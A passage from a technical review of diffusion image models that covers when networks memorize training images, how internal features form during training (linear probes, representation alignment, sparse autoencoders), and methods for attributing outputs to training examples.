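This is also proportional to width, although the formula contains no limit on capacity. If networks of all sizes train for a similar number of updates, the wider ones will copy larger datasets simply because they learn faster. Separating the two explanations would require training each network until its copy rate stopped rising.

Large learning rates are another possible cause of novelty. Bonnaire and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which found that a finite learning rate can keep a network from learning the exact formula. This makes sense because at low noise the formula changes steeply around every example, and large updates tend to overshoot narrow features. Marion and Wu's sweeps are consistent with this, since raising the learning rate made copying begin earlier, but by less than proportional scaling predicts.

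Architecture matters too, since Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula produces new images even at its optimum. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that none of these influences is the core cause, since networks with all of them still shift from copying to producing new images as N grows. The influences therefore aren't enough to prevent copying on small datasets, but they may still matter, and network width clearly changes when copying starts.

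### Copying at medium noise levels

By swapping denoisers, Dodson and colleagues found that networks learn to copy mainly at medium noise levels. They explain this with two properties of the training data. The first is the largest weight in the exact formula, which shows whether the formula returns a single example or an average. The second is coverage, the probability that a noisy version of a new image falls inside the thin shell around any training image. Each shell consists of the training image's noisy versions, which in many dimensions all lie almost exactly σ√d from the clean image.

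| Noise | What the exact formula returns | Coverage | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | A blur | High | The blur, which copies nothing |
| Medium | Nearly a single example | High | To return training images, even for new inputs |
| Light | A single example | Low | To return training images only for inputs very close to them |

For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 0.95 at σ = 2.25. Below about σ = 0.2, the shells no longer overlap, and the loss does not constrain the denoiser's output for inputs between them, so infinitely many denoisers minimize it. The network's behaviour between the shells depends on its architecture, which for images seems to favour harmless local smoothing.

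If medium noise is where copying develops, leaving it out of training should prevent copying. Dodson and colleagues tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars:

| Training method | Copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All noise levels | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| All noise levels, plus 2,000 images of pure noise as an extra class | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| No training at σ between 1 and 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

The network still has to denoise at the omitted levels when it generates an image, and it evidently does this well using what it learned at the levels on either side. On 1,024 grayscale faces, omitting a quarter of the 1,000 noise steps cut copying from 75 to 9 percent, and omitting a well-chosen tenth cut it to 43 percent. These are small datasets on which copying is severe, so it is unknown how much the method would harm a model trained on a large dataset, where the model also learns a great deal at medium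 noise levels.

These results seem to conflict with the theories of timing, which place memorization at low noise, but the scorelet bound suggests a way to reconcile them. Since the time is proportional to N/σ^ν, a network should fit individual examples soonest at the highest noise level where the formula still distinguishes them. That level is close to the range Dodson and colleagues identified, although the bound assumes very low noise and may not hold there.

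### Isolated examples

A single network can copy training images in some parts of the data while producing new images in others. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and matched each generated image with its nearest training image. They measured how isolated each training image was by averaging its squared distance to its 10 nearest neighbours. A generated image was more likely to be a copy when its nearest training image was isolated. As the training set grew, copying declined first in regions where training images were close together.

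Their theory asks whether a point has any training examples nearby. Let q be the probability that a random example falls within a fixed distance of the point. The probability that none of N examples does is

(1 − q)^N

For q = 1/10,000, this is about 90 percent with 1,000 examples and 0.7 percent with 50,000. For q = 1/100, it is already practically zero with 1,000 examples. The exact formula can return something new where it averages over many neighbours, but it has nothing to average an isolated example with. The theory predicts a sharp boundary between copied and new regions in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The measured change is gradual, which Merger and Goldt attribute mainly to the finite dimension of real images.

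The same reasoning predicts differences between classes. The networks copied pictures of cars and trucks more than pictures of aeroplanes and ships, which are more alike, probably because of their blue backgrounds. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without.

Part of the effect could come from the ratio test. Suppose two generated images each lie at distance 1 from their nearest training image. If the second-nearest training image is at distance 6, the ratio is 0.17 and the generated image counts as a copy. In a crowded region, the second-nearest might be at distance 2.5, giving a ratio of 0.4, and an equally close image would not count. Merger and Goldt measured the same distances for unseen photographs and found almost no trend, which rules out a purely geometric effect for new images but not for near-copies. By contrast, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical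 Examples* reports that models favor typical examples over isolated ones. A fixed distance cut-off, or a test based on image features, would help show how much this disagreement depends on what counts as a copy.

### Duplicates, captions and partial copies

Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the deployed models Stable Diffusion and DALL·E also reproduced a non-negligible portion of their training images. Merger and Goldt write that the known causes of such copying include duplicated images, captions, and the guidance that strengthens a caption's influence.

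The scorelet argument suggests that the network should start to copy an image that appears k times about k times sooner than an image that appears once. The repeated image makes up k/N of the training data, so its scorelet has k times the usual weight in the loss. The local coverage theory assumes independent examples, so applying it here would wrongly count the duplicates as helpful neighbours, even though averaging over identical images just returns the same image.

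Captions have a similar effect because they restrict the exact formula's average to the examples that match the caption. Merger and Goldt describe this as an increase in local sparsity, so an image in a crowded region can become isolated when the examples that don't match its caption are left out.

A model can also favour its training data without reproducing any of it. Kaiser and Kollmann use the term structural memorization for any systematic difference in how a model treats training data and unseen data, whether or not a sample is a copy. They illustrate it with a denoiser that has an adjustable error δ:

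D_δ(x, σ) = (δ²x + σ²D*(x, s)) / s², where s² = σ² + δ²

Here D* is the exact formula, and δ = 0 gives perfect copying. In the two-point example from the first section, an input of 0.3 at σ = 0.3 gives an output of about 1.00 when δ = 0, 0.93 when δ = 0.1 and 0.41 when δ = 0.5. Longer training acts like a smaller δ, so the pull towards training points strengthens gradually.

The toy model also predicts that dividing the data into more classes, or using stronger guidance, will widen the gap between training and unseen data. Both predictions fit the role of captions in copying. Kaiser and Kollmann caution that the inputs a model receives while generating images differ from noisy photographs, even at the same noise level. The amount of copying therefore cannot be inferred directly from the gap in denoising loss.

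### From small experiments to large models

The proportionality between copying time and N has held up much better than the constant of 300. In Bonnaire and colleagues' tests on artificial data, copying time was still proportional to N with the widely used Adam optimizer, but copying began after far fewer updates than with plain gradient descent. The parity networks began copying 1,024 images after about 95,000 updates, compared with 307,000 for the faces. The constant also depends on network width, the encoding of the data and the threshold for copying.

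Applied directly to a large image model trained on a billion images, the face law predicts that copying begins after 300 · N, or 300 billion, updates. Large models train for at most a few million updates, yet models such as Stable Diffusion do copy some images. Duplicates alone wouldn't explain this, because an image would have to appear about 300,000 times for copying to begin by update 1,000,000. Either the constant is much smaller for these models, or the average copying time is a poor guide to when the images most at risk are copied. Captions are a likely reason that those images would differ from the average.

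Favero and colleagues' extrapolation is more promising, because they measured the copying time on small subsets and predicted it for a larger set with the same network, optimizer and data source. But their prediction covered an eightfold increase in N, and a web-scale dataset would require an increase of many thousandfold. They also predicted when the average losses separate, whereas a developer worried about privacy needs to know when the first few images become recoverable. That could be much earlier for duplicated images with unusual captions.

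## What forms inside the network during training

FID and copying tests are based on the images a network generates. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes the noisy input. Activations change throughout training, and some of the changes occur when the network starts copying training images.

### Reading a property from activations

To test whether an activation h contains an image's class, researchers freeze the network, record h for many labelled images and train a linear probe on the recordings. The probe gives each class c the score

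w_c · h + b_c

and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only w_c and b_c. To read out a position, the probe uses a single weighted sum as its estimate of the coordinate. Keeping the probe this simple matters because a large one could work out the class for itself from almost any record of the pixels.

Even a simple probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, so it needs controls. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, ran probes on an untrained network, on the input words alone and on random numbers. For an image model, the equivalent controls would be probes on an untrained network and on the noisy image itself.

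A probe that beats these controls still doesn't prove that the network uses the property. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes 3h₁ + 0 · h₂. If h₂ identifies the class perfectly, a probe will score 100 percent, but changing h₂ would not change the image. To show that the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the image changes, as in the steering experiments with coloured shapes. A failed probe doesn't prove that the property is absent either, because it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

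An early study of this kind tracked how a network encodes position. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained a U-Net on 32-by-32-pixel images of a single soft spot and gave it the spot's coordinates as input. They reduced one layer's activations to three dimensions and found three phases:

| Phase | Arrangement of the activations | Generated images |
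|---|---|---|
| A | No clear structure | No spot, several spots or one in the wrong place |
| B | A roughly two-dimensional sheet with positions in scrambled order | Usually one spot in the wrong place |
| C | A sheet with neighbouring positions side by side | One spot in the right place |

The network seemed to learn the two coordinates jointly. When the training data covered horizontal positions ten times as finely as vertical ones, the network was generally less accurate horizontally, and the two coordinates became readable together from its activations. Since the network received the coordinates as input, the phases show how it organized them rather than how it might learn to detect position in images.

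### Class probes and the onset of copying

In a diffusion model, the accuracy of a class probe depends on the noise level. It usually peaks at an intermediate σ, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain the peak with artificial data. Each class has its own few directions, in which the data have variance 1. Detail unrelated to the class has a smaller variance, δ², in the remaining directions. Once the ideal denoiser has identified the class, it multiplies each direction by λ/(λ + σ²), like the best linear denoiser. For δ = 0.2, this gives:

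| Noise level σ | Share of the class directions kept | Share of the unrelated detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

As noise increases, the denoiser discards unrelated detail faster than class information, so the class stands out more clearly. But under very heavy noise, the denoiser can't identify the class at all, and the advantage disappears. The class therefore stands out most at an intermediate noise level. This peak remained when Li and colleagues gave trained networks clean images and changed only the noise level supplied as an input, so it isn't just a result of noisy images being hard to classify.

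They then trained a U-Net on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and probed it throughout training. At first, accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level, and the peak rose as training continued. The images the network generated looked more like those from a model that generalizes than like their nearest training images. After about twice as much training, the network was increasingly reproducing training images. Accuracy now fell steadily as the noise level σ increased, and the highest accuracy was also declining. The same change occurred with 3,680 photographs of pets and with 2,048 images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

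Li and colleagues suggest using probe accuracy to decide when to stop training, partly because it requires no external model, whereas FID relies on Inception. But a probe needs class labels, while measuring the gap between training and validation loss requires only held-out images. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, that gap appeared before the first copies of training images. The labels would be worthwhile only if the probe warned of copying earlier or more clearly than the loss gap, which researchers could check by tracking both in the same run. Li and colleagues also support their proposal by showing that probe accuracy rises as FID falls, but FID doesn't measure novelty.

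Why would copying make activations less useful for classification? Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analyse a denoiser with one hidden layer, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose the network has at least as many units as training images, and the inner product of any two images is negative. They prove that the loss then has a local minimum at which each active unit stores one training image xᵢ, scaled by

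1 / √(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)

When the input is xᵢ, only the unit that stores xᵢ activates, because every other unit receives a negative input. The output is xᵢ multiplied by ‖xᵢ‖²/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²). If the network has fewer units than images and the images form clusters, the units instead store the main directions of each cluster, and several activate at once.

In experiments, a network trained on five faces stored those faces in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 stored broader patterns. In larger models, including Stable Diffusion v1.4, copied images also produced spikier activations than new ones. A unit that responds to one training photograph is of little use for classifying a new one, which may explain the drop in probe accuracy. However, the theorem describes where training can end, not how it gets there.

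### Training a network to match another network's features

If useful internal features form slowly, supplying them from outside should speed up training. Representation alignment (REPA), introduced by Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, does this with a pretrained vision model such as DINOv2, which learned to describe images without labels. Each update adds these steps to ordinary training:

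1. Run the clean image through DINOv2, which gives a feature vector yₙ for each patch n of the image.
2. Run the noisy image through the first several blocks of the diffusion transformer and record its activation hₙ for each patch.
3. Convert hₙ to the same length as yₙ with a small trainable network g.
4. Add a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the two vectors:

L = denoising loss − λ · average over n of cos(yₙ, g(hₙ))

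Here λ sets the strength of the alignment and is usually 0.5. DINOv2's weights stay fixed, and generating images requires neither DINOv2 nor g.

Yu and colleagues tested this on SiT-XL/2, a transformer with 675 million weights, using 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images. After 400,000 updates, the FID was 7.9 with REPA and 17.2 without it. The ordinary model reached only 8.3 after 7 million updates, 17.5 times as many. With classifier-free guidance, the model trained with REPA reached an FID of 1.96 after 200 epochs, while the ordinary model reached 2.06 after 1,400, seven times as many. These comparisons exclude the computation needed to train and run DINOv2.

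Yu and colleagues conclude that learning good internal features is a major bottleneck in ordinary training. Without REPA, the transformer's features became more similar to DINOv2's over time, but the similarity remained low even after 7 million updates. In a 24-block transformer, aligning block 8 with DINOv2 gave an FID of 10.0, while aligning block 16 gave 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that earlier alignment works better because it leaves the later blocks free to model fine detail.

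But DINOv2 also brings in information from its own training, which could account for part of the gain. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two effects. After 400,000 updates, a transformer with 130 million weights had an FID of 35.2 without alignment and 22.4 with REPA. Another method, which adds no outside information because it aligns the network with deeper layers of its own averaged copy, lowered FID to 28.8, about half of REPA's improvement. Each method was run only once, so the share is approximate, but it suggests that slow feature learning is part of the problem.

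### Which features help

Yu and colleagues found that vision models whose features were better for classification also made better targets for alignment. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this with 27 vision models and found only a weak correlation between classification accuracy and FID, with a magnitude of 0.26. A better predictor was spatial structure, which they measured as

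average similarity of nearby patches − average similarity of distant patches

This and three related measures correlated with FID at about 0.85 or more. The vision model SAM2-S had a classification accuracy of only about 24 percent but was a better target than a model with 82.8 percent.

The strongest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who changed the features directly by adding DINOv2's summary of the whole image to every patch's feature vector. At the strongest setting, this raised classification accuracy from 70.7 to 78.5 percent but worsened FID from 19.2 to 25.4. The addition made all the patches more alike, so their features showed less clearly which ones belonged to the same object. Favero and colleagues' image model also produced plausible parts before coherent scenes, so an early network may lack information about which patches belong together.

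Wang, Chen and colleagues measured more directly what a diffusion transformer lacks when it is trained without alignment. Each layer of DINOv2 repeats much of the layer below, so they used linear regression to remove the part that could be predicted from the lower layer. They then tested how much of the remainder a linear probe could recover from the diffusion transformer. They scored the probe by R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average.

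Linear probes on the transformer predicted what layer 3 of DINOv2 adds with an R² of about 0.2. For what layers 9 and 12 add, R² stayed below 0.05 through 400,000 updates. A probe for the whole of layer 12 reached 0.18, but mostly by recovering content carried up from lower layers. Ordinary training therefore produced some of what the shallow layers add and almost none of what the deepest ones add. Even 0.2 is a small share of the variance, though, and a linear probe would miss features that the transformer stores in another form.

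To test whether the missing features are the useful ones, Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 14 short training runs, each aligning one block with one target. They compared the improvement in FID with measurements taken before alignment. The share of the target that the probe couldn't recover had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the improvement, while a standard measure of similarity between the block and the target had a rank correlation of −0.85. Alignment helped most where the network differed most from the target, so choosing the most similar block would have been a mistake.

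### When alignment starts to hurt

REPA's benefit does not last. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, trained SiT-XL/2 with REPA and found that switching the alignment off after 400,000 updates gave a better FID than keeping it on, but switching it off after 100,000 gave a worse one.

To find out why, they measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes favoured by the two parts of the loss. Under light noise, they found:

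| Updates | Cosine similarity | Effect of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200,000 | Positive | Supports denoising |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | Near 0 | Largely unrelated to denoising |
| Over 400,000 | Negative | Works against denoising |

The two parts of the loss agreed better under medium noise, where σ is about 1. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that DINOv2's features omit the fine detail a denoiser needs late in training, since a model trained for recognition can ignore it. REPA's early gains were almost the same when they blurred the images given to DINOv2, which supports this explanation and suggests that the gains come mainly from coarse content.

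Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that alignment should stop partway through training. In their tests, switching it off after 250,000 updates improved the final FID by 1.5 compared with leaving it on. The network kept most of what it had gained from alignment. In one run, the unrecovered share of the target fell from 0.92 to 0.44 by update 200,000 and had risen only to 0.64 by update 400,000, long after alignment had ended.

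These results raise doubts about using cosine similarity to decide where alignment is useful. Across the 14 short runs, targets with higher cosine similarity early in training brought smaller improvements. The two parts of the loss agree most when denoising is already teaching the network those features, so alignment adds little. A negative value may still be a good reason to stop aligning, but a value near zero doesn't show that alignment can no longer help.

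### Different features behind similar images

The order in which features form can vary between runs of the same training method, although these experiments treat it as a property of the method. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion autoencoder 25 times from different random starts. An encoder converted each clean image into a short code, and a diffusion model used the code to reconstruct the image from noise. The images were simple scenes with known factors such as colour and shape.

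All the runs ended with similar reconstruction quality, but only some learned a code in which separate numbers corresponded to separate factors. By 576,000 of the 3 million training images, the runs had already split into two groups. One had nearly reached its best reconstruction quality but separated the factors poorly, while the other was improving more gradually on both.

Rasal and colleagues suspect that the U-Net's skip connections reduce the need for a well-organized code, because they carry detail directly from early layers to late ones. When they disabled these connections, the factors separated better but reconstruction became much worse. Ordinary image generators have no encoder that produces such a code, so this split between reconstruction and separation may not occur in them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that separately trained diffusion models can generate nearly the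 same image from the same noise, but it is an open question which of their internal features also match.

### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only properties that researchers have thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, far more than the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

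1. Subtract a fixed vector b from the activation x and compute a score for every feature in the dictionary.
2. Set negative scores to zero, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, add the results together and add b back.
4. Compare the sum with x and adjust the dictionary to reduce the error.

For example, suppose the activation is (2, 2), b = 0, and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the scores are inner products, they are 2, 2 and 2.8. With k = 1, only the third feature remains, and it rebuilds the activation as (1.96, 1.96). A single active feature replaces two numbers with a small error. Researchers hope that each feature in a large model will correspond to something recognizable, such as fur or sky.

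In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) applied this method to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 200,000 prompts, then labelled features by comparing where they were active with where objects appeared in the finished images. For new prompts, they used the active features to predict where each object would appear.

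Accuracy here is the overlap between the predicted and actual regions divided by the total area the two cover. At the first generation step, the average was about 0.26, the same as for two equal-sized regions that share about 41 percent of their area. The model's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognizable at that point. Part of the score could come from where things usually appear in images, such as sky at the top. Comparing images generated from the same prompt with different starting noise would show how much of the prediction is specific to one image.

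Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features during generation. Early on, they could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image. Halfway through, they could no longer change the layout but could make the image look like a cartoon or a painting. Near the end, they could alter only minor texture.

This is the order in which a finished model generates layout and style, which may differ from the order in which it learned them. To find out whether it also learned layout first, researchers would have to repeat the layout test at the first generation step of many checkpoints and see when the prediction becomes accurate.

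### Following one feature across checkpoints

Training a new sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint would make such a comparison difficult, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. Dictionaries trained from different random starts also learn partly different features, as He, Shen and colleagues point out. Tinaz and colleagues faced a similar problem across noise levels because they used separate dictionaries for the early, middle and final steps. They matched features by the similarity of their labels, but features with similar labels may do different things.

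He, Shen and colleagues avoid matching altogether by fitting one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of a language model at once. They apply it to the readout, the final layer's table of vectors, with one vector w_v for each token v. The model scores a possible next token by computing h · w_v, where h is its last activation. The dictionary rebuilds each vector at each checkpoint τ as

w_v(τ) ≈ b(τ) + Σ_f a_{v,f}(τ) · D_f(τ)

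after rescaling to make the checkpoints comparable. Feature f has a separate direction D_f(τ) at each checkpoint, but its strength for a given token, z_{v,f}, is the same throughout. The coefficient a_{v,f}(τ) equals z_{v,f} when z_{v,f} · ‖D_f(τ)‖ exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. With a strength of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a feature is off while its direction has length 0.1 and on once the length reaches 0.4. It can therefore appear, rotate or fade during training while keeping the same number.

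Across four language models, the dictionaries accounted for 81 to 92 percent of the variation in the readout vectors, and each vector used about 1 to 2 percent of the features. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganized between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training.

The study also shows why outputs can be misleading about when a model learns something. After 1,000 updates, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the finished model's readout to the same activation, "are" became more likely. The activation already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early readout didn't express it. In small training runs, raising only the readout's learning rate closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

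A masked diffusion model for text also ends by scoring every token in a vocabulary, so the method should apply almost directly to its readout. Image models that predict continuous values have no vocabulary, so researchers would have to fit the dictionary to activations, as other groups have done for language models. They would also need to run every checkpoint on the same images with the same noise draws.

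Covering 32 checkpoints at three noise levels would require 96 directions for each feature, and the researchers would also have to choose between raw and averaged weights. Using one strength per feature across all these cases might be too restrictive. If an early checkpoint responds to a dog only as a brown patch, the dictionary should use separate features for the patch and the dog, but it might blend them into one that appears to have been present all along. Intervening on that feature at successive checkpoints could help detect this, because a feature that changes only colour early on and the animal later has not kept the same role.

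## Tracing what was learned back to training examples

Probes and sparse autoencoders can show when a feature appears in a network, but they don't identify the training images that produced it. Researchers estimate this with data attribution. They define an image's contribution by a counterfactual: if they removed the image and trained the model again, how would the output change? For example i,

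Δᵢ = V(model trained without example i) − V(model trained on all N examples)

where V measures the output to be explained. Ideally, V would be the probability of generating a particular picture, but that is hard to compute for a diffusion model. A common substitute is the denoising loss on that picture, called the target. A positive Δᵢ then means that the model denoises the target worse without example i.

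Measuring Δᵢ for every image in CIFAR-10 would take several training runs for each of its 50,000 images. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) points out that two runs on the same data can give different models, so the effect of each removal has to be averaged over several runs. The paper also reports that with a large enough training set, a generated image remained about equally probable whichever random half of the data was removed. Removing one image out of many thousands will usually have a far smaller effect than removing half the data, unless the model has copied that image.

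### Adding up influence across checkpoints

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, requires no retraining. It estimates how much the loss on the target fell each time the model trained on a given example. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training example and g′ the gradient of the loss on the target. With plain gradient descent, an update on the example changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, this lowers the loss on the target by about η · (g′ · g). Summing over saved checkpoints k gives

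TracIn score = Σₖ ηₖ · (g′ₖ · gₖ)

A positive score means the example helped. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* that 3 to 20 checkpoints are typical.

To see how timing affects the score, suppose a network has two weights, one for broad layout and one for fine texture. The target is a sharp photograph of a dog, and η is 0.1. At an early checkpoint, the target's gradient is (2, 1). By a late checkpoint, the network has learned the layout and the gradient is (0, 1).

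| Training image | Early gradient | Early contribution | Late gradient | Late contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog in the same pose | (2, 0) | 0.40 | (0.3, 0) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sharp photograph of a similar dog | (0.5, 1) | 0.20 | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cat in the same pose | (1.5, 1) | 0.40 | (0, −4) | −0.40 | 0 |

The blurred photograph matters early in training but not late. Looking only at the late checkpoint would make it seem irrelevant, although the model learned the layout partly from it. The total score doesn't show when an example mattered either. The blurred and sharp photographs have the same total, and the cat's total is zero because it helped early and did equal harm later.

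TracIn also differs from the counterfactual definition because it counts the immediate effect of each update but leaves out how later updates would have changed if the example had been missing.

### Why the noise level distorts the scores

In a diffusion model, the length of a gradient depends heavily on the noise level. Xie and colleagues adapted TracIn by averaging the target's gradient over many noise levels, but they computed each training example's gradient at the noise level drawn for it during training. On a model trained on 10,000 paintings, gradients tended to be longest under heavy noise, so an image that happened to draw heavy noise could appear influential for almost any target.

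They tested this on 500 paintings with scores near zero. For each one, they replaced the noise level from training with the one that gave the longest gradient. The paintings rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 when ranked by size of influence, although neither the paintings nor the model had changed.

The correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1. One training image's gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's, while another's has length 1 and a similarity of 0.9. The uncorrected products are 1.0 and 0.9, so the first image ranks higher. After the correction, the products are 0.1 and 0.9.

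For 16 targets per dataset, Xie and colleagues listed the 10 most influential training images for each target and counted how many of the listed images were distinct:

| Dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 31.3% | 95.6% |
| Paintings in two styles | 29.3% | 81.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 85.6% |

The lists became much more specific to each target, but that doesn't make them right, since randomly chosen lists would also have little overlap. In a more convincing test, Xie and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The uncorrected method often ranked zeros as the top influences on aeroplanes and did worse than random choice, while the corrected method traced both kinds of image to the right source.

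The bias can also give a false impression of when an example matters in training. One painting became influential for many targets at checkpoint 80, when the noise level sampled for it produced a large gradient. A plot of its influence over training would have shown a sudden rise that had little to do with what the model was learning.

### Estimating removal from a finished model

Influence functions estimate how the final weights would move if one example counted slightly less in the training loss. The score is

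influence = g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g

up to a factor of 1/N. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing an example moves the weights a long way where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep.

The simplest case is a model with a single weight w that minimizes the average of (w − xᵢ)²/2, so w is the mean of the data. Then H = 1 and the gradient for xᵢ is w − xᵢ. The influence function predicts that removing xᵢ will shift the mean by (w − xᵢ)/N. The true shift is (w − xᵢ)/(N − 1), so with 100 examples the estimate is 1 percent too small.

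Neural networks are harder. A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, and there are two common ways to avoid computing it:

- TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it, for example from 100 million numbers to 16,384. This roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, so the rest of the calculation can use the short versions. Researchers can store one short vector per training image and reuse it for every target.
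- K-FAC keeps the full gradients but treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian by two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with 2 million.

To compare the two, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on random halves of a dataset and checked whether each method ranked the resulting changes in loss correctly. K-FAC did better than TRAK in every setting. It also did better than D-TRAK, a variant that replaces the denoising loss with the squared size of the network's output. D-TRAK has no theoretical justification but often works better than TRAK.

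Even the K-FAC method was better at finding influential images than at predicting the size of their effect. It predicted that removing training data would often lower the loss on a generated image, but doing so nearly always raised the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore recommend influence functions for exploring a model's behaviour, but do not yet consider them accurate enough for copyright disputes.

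Unlike TracIn, these methods normally use only the final weights. Wang, Song and colleagues note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) that an influence function gives two identical examples the same score even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end.

### Attributing a concept instead of a whole image

For a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu, the owner of the character would want to know which training images taught the model about Pikachu, but a method that scores the whole picture may return other pencil drawings. *Concept-TRAK* changes both gradients in the influence formula to separate the two:

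1. For the target, it compares the network's output for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its output for "pencil drawing", given the same noisy image. The difference is the direction that adds Pikachu.
2. For each training image, it uses the direction that would move the denoiser's estimate towards that image.
3. It calculates how each direction would change the weights, scales the resulting gradients to length 1 and compares them in TRAK's shortened form.

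It also replaces random noise draws with noisy images obtained by running the sampler backwards, so the scores don't depend on chance.

The main test used the coloured shapes described earlier. A model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles had to generate red triangles, which were not in its training data. For each red triangle, the researchers measured the share of the top 10 training images that shared its shape or colour. The comparison included D-TRAK and another TRAK variant, DAS, which compares the model's predictions instead of its losses.

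| Method | Right shape | Right colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The other methods could not have averaged more than 0.50, because they return one list per image and no training image is both red and a triangle. Each entry can therefore be right about at most one concept. The result shows that answering questions about concepts requires a separate list for each one, but not that Concept-TRAK is better at measuring influence in general. On CelebA photographs, Concept-TRAK scored 0.97 for a combination withheld from training (eyeglasses, male and smiling), compared with 0.67 for DAS. For combinations in the training data, DAS scored slightly higher, with 0.96 against 0.92 for Concept-TRAK.

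In another test, the researchers taught Stable Diffusion v1.4 a new word from a few example pictures and mixed those pictures with 100,000 others. In a run with 48 generated images, the share of cases in which the method found the examples among its top 10 rose from 0.04 with plain TRAK to 0.955 with Concept-TRAK. The last change, scaling gradients to equal length, raised the share from 0.564 to 0.955, so noise-level bias seems to matter here as well. The test is weak evidence about concepts learned during ordinary training, because the examples had changed only the vector for the new word, not the network's weights.

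Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, repeated the test with withheld red triangles. Their method compares internal activations with and without the concept at several noise levels. About 92 percent of its top 10 images had the right shape and 94 percent the right colour. These tests measure whether a method finds images that contain a concept, which a simple search of the labels could also do. They don't show whether those images taught the model the concept.

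### Checking attributions by retraining

Retraining without the selected images tests influence more directly. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, used this procedure:

1. Train a model and generate 20 images from fixed starting noise.
2. For each generated image, select the 2 percent of training images with the highest scores.
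3. Remove all the selected images, up to 40 percent of the data, and retrain from scratch.
4. Generate the 20 images again from the same noise and measure how much they have changed.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen removals as a control.

Random removal works as a control because removing even 40 percent of the data at random leaves the generated images very similar. The method is scored by AUC, the probability that an image changes more after targeted removal than after random removal. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

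Serrà and colleagues' own method, MUCS, reverses the question. It fine-tunes the model to become worse at denoising a generated image and then checks which training images it has also become worse at denoising. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, introduced TID, which uses K-FAC to estimate how much removing an example would change the score around a generated image. They compared the methods over six runs per dataset:

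| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 paintings | MS-COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (CLIP features) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
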